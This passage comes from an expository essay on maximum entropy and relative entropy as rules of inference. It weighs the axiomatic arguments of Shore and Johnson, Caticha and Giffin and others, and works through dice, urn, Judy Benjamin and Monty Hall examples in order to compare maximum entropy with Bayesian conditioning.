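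Caticha and Giffin explain the difficulty by distinguishing systems that we *believe* to be independent from systems that we *know* to be independent. The derivation above concerns belief. The player has no evidence against independence, so the measure itself must preserve it. If the player knows that the systems are independent, this knowledge is a further constraint, and the search covers only product distributions. The measure no longer has to produce independence, and a whole family passes the test:

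D_η(P‖Q) = (Σ p^(η+1) q^(−η) − 1) / (η(η + 1)).

For a product distribution, the sum in this formula splits into one factor for each system, so the best choice for one system does not depend on the other. Karbelkar had shown that members of the family pass the test, and Caticha and Giffin proved that no other measure does. The formula becomes relative entropy as η approaches 0, and relative entropy with the two distributions swapped as η approaches −1. With a uniform prior, the members give the same answers as the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, which are generalisations of ordinary entropy.

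The members give different distributions when the constraint is an average. In the two-ball urn from the first section, the prior is uniform over zero, one and two red balls, and the expected number of red balls is 1.5. The distributions that satisfy this constraint have the form (a, 1/2 − 2a, 1/2 + a). Setting η = 1 minimises the sum of squared probabilities, 6a² − a + 1/2, which is lowest when a is 1/12.

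| Measure | No red balls | One red ball | Two red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = −1 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.637 |
| η = 0 (relative entropy) | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| η = 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

The choice of measure can also determine whether a hypothesis keeps any probability at all. If the expected number is 1.7, η = 1 gives (0, 0.3, 0.7), while relative entropy gives (0.052, 0.197, 0.752). An urn with no red balls is compatible with an average of 1.7, yet η = 1 gives that hypothesis zero probability, and Bayes' rule would keep it at zero whatever was drawn later. Every positive η can produce such zeros. A reasoner who objects to them can reject the positive values without experimental evidence, but the values between −1 and 0 remain.

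Every member of the family with η above −1 is an f-divergence that satisfies the conditions of the Jensen argument, so all of these members give the same rule for conditioning, and Bayes' rule is not at stake. But the family casts doubt on the claim that consistency alone determines one general principle of inference.

### Fixing the parameter by experiment

Caticha and Giffin reply in two steps. They first argue that η must be the same everywhere. It can't vary from person to person, because two people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion. So it can depend only on the system under study. Suppose a system on Earth has parameter η₁ and an independent system in a distant galaxy has η₂. A joint inference about both uses a single η, and the result agrees with the separate inferences only if η equals both η₁ and η₂. Any other system on Earth is also independent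 of the distant one, so its parameter must equal η₂ too, even if the system is correlated with its neighbours.

This argument assumes that one member of the family can handle the joint problem. Someone who thinks that different systems need different measures could reject this assumption. Caticha and Giffin conclude only what a general measure must look like if one exists.

Caticha and Giffin's second step is empirical. Jaynes had shown that statistical mechanics is a theory of inference with η = 0, and it succeeds for systems in or near thermal equilibrium. They call this success "an experimental fact without any known exceptions" and conclude that the universal value of η is 0.

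A foundation for scientific method that rests on a scientific success looks circular. To get from gases to every future inference, we have to generalise from observed cases, which is the kind of reasoning that Hume questioned. Caticha and Giffin have no answer to Hume here, but the argument is less circular than it looks. Bayes' rule is the same for every η above −1, so a physicist could treat η as an unknown and use the rule to learn its value from experiments, without presupposing that η = 0. However, this procedure uses Bayes' rule before the maximum entropy principle is complete, so the finished principle can hardly justify the rule.

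The large-sample argument from the first section may also explain the success with gases, but it does not carry over to a doctor with one patient. Korbel (2026) gives the counting behind that argument in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*. If n particles each occupy one of several states, the number of arrangements with frequencies p is n!/Π(np)!, which for large n grows roughly as exp(nH(P)). When n is large, a distribution with slightly higher entropy therefore has far more arrangements. Korbel also notes that different entropies can produce the same distribution if the constraints differ too, so a successful prediction tests the entropy and the constraint together.

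### The dispute over correlated systems

Physicists have argued about the same axiom because some of them, including Constantino Tsallis, use generalised entropies for systems with long-range interactions or strong correlations. According to Korbel, Steve Pressé and colleagues argued in 2013 that such entropies introduce biases that the data don't warrant. They took system independence to mean that separate constraints should give an independent joint distribution. Tsallis replied in 2015 that this reading is unsuitable for strongly correlated systems, and Pressé's group defended it later that year.

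The two single-ball urns illustrate the complaint. Each ball is red with probability 0.7, and neither supplier has mentioned the other's urn.

| | Relative entropy | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Only the first red | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Only the second red | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Neither red | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With η = 1, two unrelated reports produce a negative correlation between the draws, so the player who sees a red ball in the first urn must lower the probability of red in the second from 0.70 to 0.64.

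Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, took the other side. They showed that the original axioms allow a one-parameter class of entropies, and discussed applications to a pair of quantum bits and to particles from proton collisions. Korbel argues that requiring an independent joint distribution adds information the player doesn't have, namely that there are no correlations. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, add that this requirement restricts which systems one can describe. If the parts are always independent, the effective number of configurations multiplies as they combine, so it must grow exponentially with the size of the system. In some systems it grows differently, such as a model of n magnetic coins that can stick together in groups, where it grows roughly as n^n.

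Knowing nothing about a correlation differs from knowing that there is none, but the player still has to give the four combinations some probabilities. Choosing η = 1 fixes the correlation at −0.19, for which there is no evidence either. A physicist who knows that a system is correlated can include that knowledge in the prior or the constraints. Choosing η to fit the system may be a good way to model its correlations, but it is a different task from finding a universal rule of inference.

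Korbel, and Ferro and colleagues, defend the wider family with a weaker reading of the axiom, in which a joint inference need only give each system the same probabilities as a separate inference would, even if the systems come out correlated. Yet η = 1 can fail even this test, because adding an unrelated urn to the description can change the player's beliefs about the first. For two of the two-ball urns, each with an expected 1.5 red balls, minimising the sum of squares over all nine combinations gives each urn the probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), whereas a separate inference gives (0.083, 0.333, 0.583).

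The discrepancy disappears if the player searches only among product distributions, as in Caticha and Giffin's version. But this requires the player to know that the systems are independent, so it doesn't help with the correlated systems that motivated the generalised entropies.

### Invariance under reformulation

*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, by Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, tries to close Uffink's gap in a different way. Its guiding idea is that an inference should not change when someone restates the problem in an equivalent form. The running example is inferring how many people are in each room of a building with several floors.

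The first requirement is that a report about floor 1 should not affect conclusions about floors 2 and 3 if nothing connects them. The second is that a report that gives only floor totals should lead to the same floor totals whether or not the description includes rooms. The third is that the way a floor's total divides among its rooms should not depend on that total if there is no information about the rooms. Together with some technical conditions, these three requirements lead to the f-divergences, the same broad class that Caticha and Giffin reach before they use independence.

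The next requirement is that when there is separate information about a floor's total and about the ratios between its rooms, revising the total should not change the inferred ratios. This narrows the f-divergences to the α-divergences, which are another name for the same one-parameter family as before. To reach relative entropy, Trésor and colleagues add a last requirement, which extends the idea from totals to weighted totals. In their illustration, each room has a rent per occupant, and changing the floor's total rent should not change the inferred ratios between its rooms, because the total carries no information about how the rent is divided.

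The illustration does not support the conclusion. Suppose a floor has two rooms, with a prior count of one person in each, and rents of $1 and $2 per person. The number of people is unknown. If the total rent is $6, minimising Σ P ln(P/Q) puts 2.62 times as many people in the more expensive room as in the cheaper one. If the total is $12, the ratio is 3.80. Minimising Σ P²/Q, the counterpart of η = 1, gives a ratio of 2 in both cases. So in this example relative entropy fails the requirement, while Σ P²/Q, which the requirement was supposed to exclude, meets it. The formal axiom is more elaborate, since it also requires inferences under several different weightings to agree. The case for the last step has to rest on that version, which is much less intuitive than the requirement about floors and rooms.

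Even apart from this problem, the hierarchy supports part of Uffink's criticism. Singling out relative entropy takes more than restating a problem by splitting it up or describing it more coarsely. It also requires judgements about which pieces of information are irrelevant to each other, and a critic can accept the early judgements while rejecting the last.

### Whether subset independence assumes Bayes' rule

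Toda's charge of circularity in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* concerns a different axiom, subset independence. The doctor's case shows why the charge has merit. The two combinations with a positive test form a subset, within which the prior conditional probabilities are 0.429 for infection and 0.571 for no infection. If a positive result carries no information about how probability divides within this subset, the division should stay the same under Johnson and Shore's added axiom. Subset independence requires the same division when the doctor updates all four combinations together. All the probability now lies in the subset, so the new probability of infection is 0.429.

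That is Bayes' rule, and the argument for it uses neither entropy nor system independence, so the long dispute about η doesn't affect this part of the derivation. Similarly, in the building, if the division of people among a floor's rooms doesn't depend on the floor's total, it stays the same when we learn that everyone is on that floor. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* therefore describes conditioning as "the content of a single consistency axiom".

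Toda makes the same charge against Claude Shannon's 1948 axioms for entropy, one of which gives the entropy of a choice made in two stages. The charge is less convincing here because Shannon's axiom relates probabilities held at one time, so it needs conditional probabilities but no rule for changing beliefs. Subset independence connects old conditional probabilities with new ones, and someone who doubts Bayes' rule questions that connection.

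The premises of every valid argument entail its conclusion, so entailment alone doesn't make the axioms useless. They could still persuade someone who finds subset independence obvious in other cases. A person who agrees that news about the house should not change the relative chances of places in the car would have to explain why the doctor's test is different. The stubborn colleague who keeps the probability of infection at 0.2 can answer that a positive result does bear on how probability divides between infection and no infection among the positive cases. Saying that the test gives no information about that division assumes what the colleague denies.

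Toda avoids taking subset independence as an axiom only by assuming maximal conservatism, which the colleague can also reject. Shore and Johnson's axioms give someone who rejects both premises consistently no independent reason to adopt Bayes' rule.

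## A die with a known average: maximum entropy against conditioning

Maximum entropy and conditioning give the same result when the information is an event, but information often comes as an average, and then only maximum entropy seems to apply. Jaynes explained the principle with a die. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, uses a version in which a person who knows nothing about the die gives each face a probability of 1/6, and so expects an average of 3.5. The person then learns that the die is biased and that its expected roll is 5. Like the report about the expected number of red balls in the urn, this information doesn't describe an event among the possible outcomes, so the person can't condition on it.

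### The exponential answer

Write p_i for the probability of face i. To maximise the entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, under the conditions Σ p_i = 1 and Σ i p_i = 5, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition, μ to the first and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

−ln p_i − 1 + μ + λi = 0.

The solution is p_i = C e^(λi), where C is a constant, so each face is e^λ times as probable as the one below it. For the probabilities to add up to 1 and average 5, this factor must be about 1.877, which makes λ about 0.630. The probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are then

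0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478.

This distribution, P\*, has the highest entropy of any with an average roll of 5. The logarithm of its probability for roll i is ln C + λi, which averages ln C + 5λ under every distribution P with that average roll. The relative entropy D(P‖P\*) therefore equals H(P\*) − H(P). Relative entropy is never negative, so no such P has higher entropy than P\*, which has 1.367 nats. A die that lands only on 4 and 6, equally often, also averages 5, but its entropy is 0.693 nats.

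### A theorem about prior certainty

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what would follow if these answers were also conditional probabilities. Suppose that, before learning anything, the person regards "the average is a" as possible evidence for each a between 1 and 6, and that conditioning on it would give the maximum entropy answer. By the law of total probability, the prior probability of any event must then equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of the evidence for each. Friedman and Shimony showed that this requirement is almost impossible to meet.

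For the die, the proof is short. Pair 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, so that every pair is centred on 3.5. If λ is not zero, e^(λx) is a strictly convex function of x, and therefore

e^(3λ) + e^(4λ) < e^(2λ) + e^(5λ) < e^λ + e^(6λ).

So the event "3 or 4" gets less than 1/3 of the probability unless the average is 3.5, where λ is zero and it gets exactly 1/3. It gets 0.320 if the average is 4 or, by symmetry, 3, and 0.208 if the average is 5 or 2. But the uniform prior gives "3 or 4" exactly 1/3. Since none of the possible posteriors exceeds 1/3, their weighted average can equal 1/3 only if those below it have no weight. The person must therefore have been certain in advance that the average would be 3.5.

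The original theorem assumed that one of the possible values equals their mean, so it did not cover an ordinary die, which has no face with 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed this assumption with a convexity argument that works for any three or more distinct values. The theorem does not apply to a coin, because with only two outcomes the average fixes both probabilities and leaves nothing to determine by maximizing entropy.

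Friedman and Shimony were thinking of physics, where the outcomes are a system's energy levels, the average is its mean energy, and λ = 0 corresponds to infinite temperature. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, points out that a physicist who knows only the energy levels would have to be certain that the surroundings are infinitely hot.

### Whether the certainty is harmless

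Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no difficulty. "The expected value is the mean" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution, and they held that the two statements mean the same thing. Friedman replied that the statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy. Someone who has measured the average as 3.5 knows more than someone who has measured nothing. The problem is that evidence about the average could lower the probability of a middle value but never raise it, not that the distributions coincide at 3.5. If a Bayesian knows this and thinks such evidence might arrive, the prior probability was too high.

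Gage and Hestenes, two other defenders of Jaynes, argued that the background information does imply a definite average, since a uniform prior has an expected value of 3.5. Friedman accepted the calculation but denied that it makes the person certain of the die's average. Someone who thinks the die might be loaded in either direction can have an expected value of 3.5 for a roll without believing that the die's average is 3.5.

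In 1972, Arthur Hobson more boldly accepted the certainty as reasonable. According to Shimony, Hobson applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of rolls. If nothing in the data links one roll to another, the principle makes the rolls independent, with a probability of 1/6 for each face. The law of large numbers then gives a long-run average of 3.5 with probability one. Hobson argued that an inductive prediction can have probability one and still be wrong if the data behind it omit something important. Someone who knew that the die was weighted near one face would have different data and so would predict a different average.

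Shimony answered by considering where the die's centre of mass might be. The background information implies that it lies somewhere inside the die. If it is closer to one face, the opposite face comes up more often, and almost every off-centre position produces a long-run average other than 3.5. An average of 3.5 can therefore have a probability of one only if the positions that bias the average have a total probability of zero, even though they make up nearly the whole volume of the die. A person who claims to know nothing about how probable each position is can hardly rule all of them out.

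Hobson could have replied that using the same die for every roll is a link, so his theorem doesn't apply to this case. But this reply would not have defended Jaynes against Friedman and Shimony, because their argument concerns a single roll and never assumes independence. Shimony also objected to how the principle treats data that contain no information about links between trials. Such data don't exclude a link, yet Hobson's calculation assigns zero probability to the existence of any link that would shift the average.

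Shimony has the stronger argument. Hobson is right that a prediction with probability one can fail, but someone who gave every biased die a probability of zero can't later come to believe in one by conditioning, however many sixes turn up.

### Conditioning on long sequences

Conditioning can still give the exponential distribution if it is applied to sequences of N rolls instead of one roll. Each of the 6^N possible sequences starts with the same probability. "The average of these N rolls is 5" is now an event, and conditioning on it means discarding every sequence with a different average. The remaining sequences are still equally probable. The table gives the resulting probabilities for the first roll.

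| Rolls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Prior probability of an average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 | 0.0014 |
| Limit | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 | 0 |

With three rolls, for example, ten sequences add up to 15. Four of them begin with a 6, three with a 5, two with a 4 and one with a 3. With ten rolls, the probabilities for the first roll are close to the maximum entropy values, and they converge to those values as the number of rolls grows.

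Van Campenhout and Cover's *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (1981) proves this by replacing the fair die with a loaded one whose face i has the maximum entropy probability C e^(λi). A sequence of N rolls of this die has probability C^N e^(λS), where S is the sum of the rolls. Sequences with the same sum are therefore equally probable, as they are for the fair die, so conditioning on a sum of 5N gives the same result for both dice. But the loaded die's expected average is already 5. When N is large, learning that this average occurred tells us very little about any single roll, so the first roll keeps its maximum entropy probabilities. The result also holds for non-uniform starting distributions. The limit is then the distribution with the given average that has the lowest relative entropy to the starting one. The result can fail if a distribution's tails are too heavy. For Cauchy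 variables, which have no mean, conditioning on any finite average has no effect in the limit.

Jaynes knew of this agreement. In the passage that Foley and Scharfenaker quote, he treated it as a reason to prefer maximum entropy, which gives the same answer without requiring a calculation over long sequences. The philosopher Brian Skyrms drew the opposite conclusion in 1985, arguing that maximum entropy inference is a special case of conditioning. On this view, maximum entropy is a shorter way to get a result that one could also calculate with Bayes' rule.

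The last column of the table shows how improbable an average of 5 is for a fair die. For large N, the probability that N rolls average 5 is roughly exp(−0.424N). The constant is the relative entropy from the uniform distribution to the maximum entropy one, 1.792 − 1.367, up to rounding. This is an instance of Sanov's theorem, which Sakthivadivel (2025) reviews in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*. The probability of observing a given set of frequencies falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate equal to their relative entropy to the true distribution. If a large sample has an improbable average, its frequencies are therefore almost certainly close to the least improbable ones that give that average, which explains the large-sample result in the first section.

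If a die is fair, the probability that 100 rolls average 5 is about 10^(−20). Few people who saw that average would still believe the die was fair. Anyone who had given even one chance in a million to its being loaded in the maximum entropy way would now be practically certain that it was loaded. But a uniform distribution over sequences is the one a fair die produces, so it describes someone who is sure the die is fair, although the example began with someone who knew nothing about it. The uniform distribution also makes the rolls independent, so each face still has probability 1/6 on the next roll after we learn the average of the first N. The exponential distribution applies only to the rolls that went into the average.

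### Seidenfeld's criticism and Yu's defence

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to Skyrms's proposal in 1986 by appealing to Friedman and Shimony's theorem. By that theorem, a larger space of possibilities can make the maximum entropy answers into conditional probabilities only if it also makes an average of 3.5 practically certain. The sequences fit this result. For any finite N, they match maximum entropy only approximately, and the person isn't quite certain of the average. As N grows, the match improves and the probability concentrates on averages near 3.5. Seidenfeld concluded that the agreement holds only in a degenerate model, one that puts all the probability on a single value, and that maximum entropy therefore doesn't extend conditioning.

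Yu defends Skyrms with two arguments. The first is that probability one in an infinite space is weaker than certainty. Almost every infinite sequence of rolls averages 3.5, but some average 5, and someone who learns that the average is 5 can consider only those sequences.

This is true, but it doesn't make conditioning possible. An exact length also has probability zero, but we can round it to the nearest millimetre and condition on that. In the space of infinite sequences, the whole range of averages from 4.9 to 5.1 has probability zero, as does every range that excludes 3.5, so even with rounding, the ratio that defines the conditional probability is 0/0. Skyrms's construction gives a definite answer only because it first conditions on a finite number of rolls and then lets that number grow.

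Yu's second, more general argument is that fixing two of the following limits the third: the prior over the faces, the rule for responding to evidence and the prior over possible evidence. For instance, someone could keep maximum entropy as the rule and give up the uniform prior over faces. If they thought averages of 2 and 5 equally probable, and no other average possible, they would have to give faces 1 and 6 a probability of 0.249 each, and faces 3 and 4 only 0.104 each. Yu considers it unreasonable to abandon a uniform prior over the faces merely because of the kind of evidence that might turn up.

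Yu tries a deliberately arbitrary rule to show that the problem isn't peculiar to maximum entropy. The rule splits the probability between the two whole numbers on either side of the reported average, so an average of 4.3 gives 0.7 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. This rule, too, limits the prior over evidence, and every enlargement of the outcome space has some such effect. Yu sees no qualitative difference between a constraint that puts all the probability at 3.5 and one that spreads it out. Critics must therefore either stop relying on the theorem or concede that conditioning can't handle information from outside the original outcomes.

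Yu is right that no enlargement is neutral. With a uniform prior over faces, the law of total probability requires the possible averages to have a mean of 3.5 under any rule that agrees with conditioning and respects the reported average. But that is a mild requirement. Under the arbitrary rule, for example, the person could give a probability of 1/6 to each whole-number average from 1 to 6. Someone with that prior takes the possibility of a loaded die seriously and, unlike someone whose prior is degenerate, can learn about it by conditioning.

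Yu also describes a space that avoids degeneracy. It consists of all probability distributions over the six faces, instead of sequences, and has a uniform prior. Each face still has a prior probability of 1/6. The possible averages now have a standard deviation of 0.65 around 3.5, and the probability of an average above 5 is 1/120. To condition on an average of 5, the person keeps only the distributions with this average and takes their mean. These distributions form a four-dimensional simplex with five corners, so their mean is the mean of the corners. One corner is a die that always lands on 5. The other four are dice that land only on 6 and one of the faces from 1 to 4, in the proportions that give an average of 5. The result differs from the maximum entropy distribution, and the theorem implies that the two must differ for at least some averages.

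| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Conditioning, uniform prior over distributions | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |
| Conditioning, prior concentrated near the fair die | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |

The last row comes from a prior whose density is proportional to the product of the six probabilities raised to a power k, in the limit of large k. Like Skyrms's construction, this prior makes an average of 3.5 practically certain, but it doesn't lead to maximum entropy. The resulting distribution minimises relative entropy with the two distributions swapped, which is the η = −1 member of the family that Shore and Johnson's axioms failed to exclude. Near-certainty that the die is fair is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the maximum entropy answers, which also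 depend on representing ignorance by counting sequences.

Yu also argues against a uniform prior over the averages themselves. Yu says it would conflict with the uniform prior over faces or require a separate formula for each kind of evidence, such as averages and variances, whereas maximum entropy treats every kind the same way. But a critic can use a uniform prior over distributions instead. That prior isn't uniform over averages, and it handles a report about the average or the variance the same way, by discarding the distributions that disagree with the report.

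The critic can't claim any special authority for that prior. Another prior over distributions would give a different answer, as the last two rows show, and conditioning doesn't determine which prior to use. Yu's defence shows that maximum entropy gives a definite answer where Bayes' rule needs a further assumption. It doesn't make maximum entropy a special case of Bayes' rule, except for someone who was practically sure beforehand that the evidence would be uninformative.

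### When the average comes from a sample

The person in Yu's example learns that the expected roll is 5. In practice, someone rolls the die repeatedly and calculates the average. Uffink (1996) points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that turning these data into a constraint requires a further rule. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities. The choice of rule also strongly affects whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning.

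A single roll is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose someone rolls the die once and gets a 5. The sample average is 5, so the usual rule gives the exponential distribution with mean 5, which makes a 6 nearly twice as probable as a 5 on the next roll. If we instead start with the uniform prior over distributions and condition on the result, face i has probability (n_i + 1)/(N + 6), where n_i is the number of times it has come up in N rolls. The probability of another 5 is therefore 2/7, and every other face has probability 1/7.

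More data don't remove the disagreement. Ten 5s average 5, and so do five 4s and five 6s together. The usual rule gives the same six probabilities in both cases, including 0.478 for a 6. Conditioning on the ten 5s gives a probability of 0.688 for another 5 and 0.063 for each of the other faces, while conditioning on the mixed sample gives 0.375 each for 4 and 6. The order of the faces depends only on how the manufacturer painted the spots, and somebody who has seen every roll has no reason to keep only the average.

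A defender of maximum entropy could add the missing information as further constraints. But *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* explains that if the constraints set the probability of every face to its observed frequency, the only distribution that satisfies them is the observed frequencies themselves. After a single roll of 5, the person would be certain that every future roll will be a 5. To get a more sensible result, the analyst has to choose which features of the data to use, which amounts to choosing a statistical model. With the average alone, the maximum entropy answer is the same as a maximum-likelihood fit of the model in which p_i is proportional to e^(λi). That model may be good, but the maximum entropy principle gives no reason to believe it, and a run of ten 5s is evidence against it.

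Physicists seldom run into this problem. They can't observe individual molecules, so they have little besides averages to work with, and a gas contains so many molecules that its measured energy per molecule is almost exactly the expected value. According to the notes, even a large system can be an exception. In some models of random networks, the probable networks fall into two groups, with the expected value in a gap between them. A model that matches the observed average then makes the observed network very improbable.

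Another response is to admit that the sample leaves the expected value uncertain. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), which predates the paper of the same title by Ferro and colleagues, reports that Jaynes considered three approaches: treating the measured averages as exact, extending the method to cover uncertainty about them, and adding constraints on the variance. Jaynes dismissed the extension as ad hoc, but the paper argues that the laws of probability require it and that the other two approaches are untenable.

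Friedman tried a simpler version, in which the evidence only places the expected value within a range. If the range is 4.5 to 5.5, maximum entropy selects the distribution for exactly 4.5, because that end is closest to the uniform distribution, and the rest of the range has no influence. If the range includes 3.5, the principle returns the uniform distribution, the same one it gives with no evidence. This version does not avoid the theorem either, since the person must now be certain in advance that the range will include 3.5.

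Much of this dispute depends on whether "the expected roll is 5" describes the die or a person's degrees of belief. If it describes the die, it is a hypothesis about how the die is loaded. The person can give that hypothesis a prior probability and condition on it, as in the space of distributions, and the exponential answer has no special status. If it describes the person's degrees of belief, it is a decision about what to believe, not something they could discover by rolling the die. The reason for that decision has to come from outside maximum entropy.

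## The Judy Benjamin problem: learning a conditional probability

Like an average, a reported conditional probability is information that Bayes' rule can't take in directly. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, illustrated the problem with a story adapted from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Half of the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area. Judy can't make sense of her map, so she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She reaches her base by radio. The duty officer doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but tells her, before the radio goes dead, that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

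The popular answer is that Judy should still assign probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory, since the officer said nothing about which territory she is in. The Red headquarters area then gets 3/8 and the Red second company area 1/8. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) reports that van Fraassen's audiences overwhelmingly answered this way. The maximum entropy principle gives a different probability for Blue territory.

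### Why Blue becomes more probable

Let b be the new probability of Blue and q the reported probability. The relative entropy to the prior has one part for the division between Blue and Red and another for the division within Red, weighted by the probability of Red:

D = b ln(2b) + (1 − b) ln(2(1 − b)) + (1 − b) d(q),

where d(q) = ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the relative entropy of the reported split to an even one. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

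b/(1 − b) = e^(d(q)).

For q = 3/4, d(q) is 0.131 and b is 0.533. The Red headquarters area gets probability 0.351 and the Red second company area 0.117. Judy has to revise the split within Red, which adds less to the total when Red is less probable, so the minimisation moves some probability to Blue.

| Reported probability q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probability of Blue | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.667 |

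The result is symmetric around q = 1/2, so every report except 1/2 raises the probability of Blue. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to indulge in "wishful thinking", which grows stronger as the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters increases.

The more serious problem is that Judy can foresee the change. Grove and Halpern consider the case where she knows that a report of this kind is coming, with some value of q other than 1/2. Every such report would raise her probability of Blue, so it seems she should raise it now, before hearing the report. If she thought all values of q equally likely, she would expect her probability of Blue to rise to about 0.55 while still holding it at 0.5.

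A bookmaker could exploit this. Before the message, Judy thinks $50 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Blue territory, and the bookmaker buys one from her. After the message, she thinks the ticket is worth $53.27 and buys it back, losing $3.27 wherever she is. The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the officer will say, because any report other than 1/2 produces a profit. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012) argue in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* that rational coherence rules out what they call deceptive updating, and that minimising relative entropy does not cohere with rational belief in a wide class of cases.

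P. M. Williams, who had derived conditioning from relative entropy, offered van Fraassen a defence of the maximum entropy answer. If q is 1, Judy in effect learns that she is not in the Red second company area. Conditioning on that event raises Blue from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, the same value that maximum entropy gives. A rule that keeps Blue at 1/2 for every q below 1 must therefore either contradict conditioning at q = 1 or jump suddenly to 2/3. According to Grove and Halpern, van Fraassen came to regard this argument as a decisive refutation of the popular answer. But conditioning gives 2/3 only under an assumption about how Judy got the information.

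### Monty Hall and coarsening at random

The Monty Hall problem depends on the same assumption. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Should the player switch to door 2? Someone who conditions on "the car is not behind door 3" gives each remaining door a probability of 1/2 and sees no reason to switch. Minimising relative entropy under the constraint that door 3 has probability 0 gives the same probabilities.

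Both calculations ignore the host's rules. The host always opens a door that the player didn't pick and that hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3, and we can suppose the choice is random. The probability that the host opens door 3 is then 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1, or 1/2. Conditioning on the host's action leaves door 1 at (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3, and raises door 2 to 2/3, so the player should switch.

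Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities* (not Caticha and Giffin's paper of the same title), distinguish a naive space, which lists only where the car might be, from a sophisticated space, which also lists what the host might do. For conditioning in the naive space to give the right answer, the probability of receiving the message must be the same in every possibility that the message leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The Monty Hall problem violates it, because the host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2.

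No change in the host's habits would fix this completely. A host who opens door 3 whenever possible satisfies the condition for door 3. But if that host opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, while naive conditioning would still give that a probability of 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that when the only two possible messages overlap, the condition can hold for both only if the overlap has probability 0 or 1. The structure of the messages guarantees the condition only when no two can both be true. The doctor's joint prior met this requirement because it listed both test results, which can't occur together.

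How Judy should respond to the news that she isn't in the Red second company area depends on how she got it. Suppose a sensor covers that area alone and reports whether she is there. If she is in any of the other three areas, it is certain to report "not there", so naive conditioning is safe and the probability that she is in Blue territory rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose instead that an officer who knows where she is always names one Red area where she isn't. If she is in the Red headquarters area, the officer has to name the second company area. If she is in Blue territory, the officer picks one of the two at random. The probability that the officer names the second company area is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Half of that comes from the cases where she is in Blue territory, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Williams's limiting case therefore supports the maximum entropy answer only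 if Judy's information came from something like the sensor.

People often can't check whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, with finitely many possible messages, the message frequencies alone can never show that it fails. In a drug trial, for example, analysts may assume that patients who drop out would have responded like those who stayed. The data from those who stayed can't test this assumption. In one study, physicians judged that the drug affected the two groups very differently.

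*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for people who don't know how the source chooses its messages. In its example, someone is told either that a die roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the die is fair and the source chooses at random between the two messages when the roll is 3 or 4, the first message makes 1 and 2 each twice as probable as 3 and 4. Naive conditioning would make all four equally probable.

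### The report as evidence about the officer

Grove and Halpern apply this lesson to the original report of 3/4. They treat the report as a true statement about what the officer believes, and Judy can condition on that statement in a large enough space. Van Fraassen had instead treated the report as an instruction to Judy to make her beliefs satisfy it.

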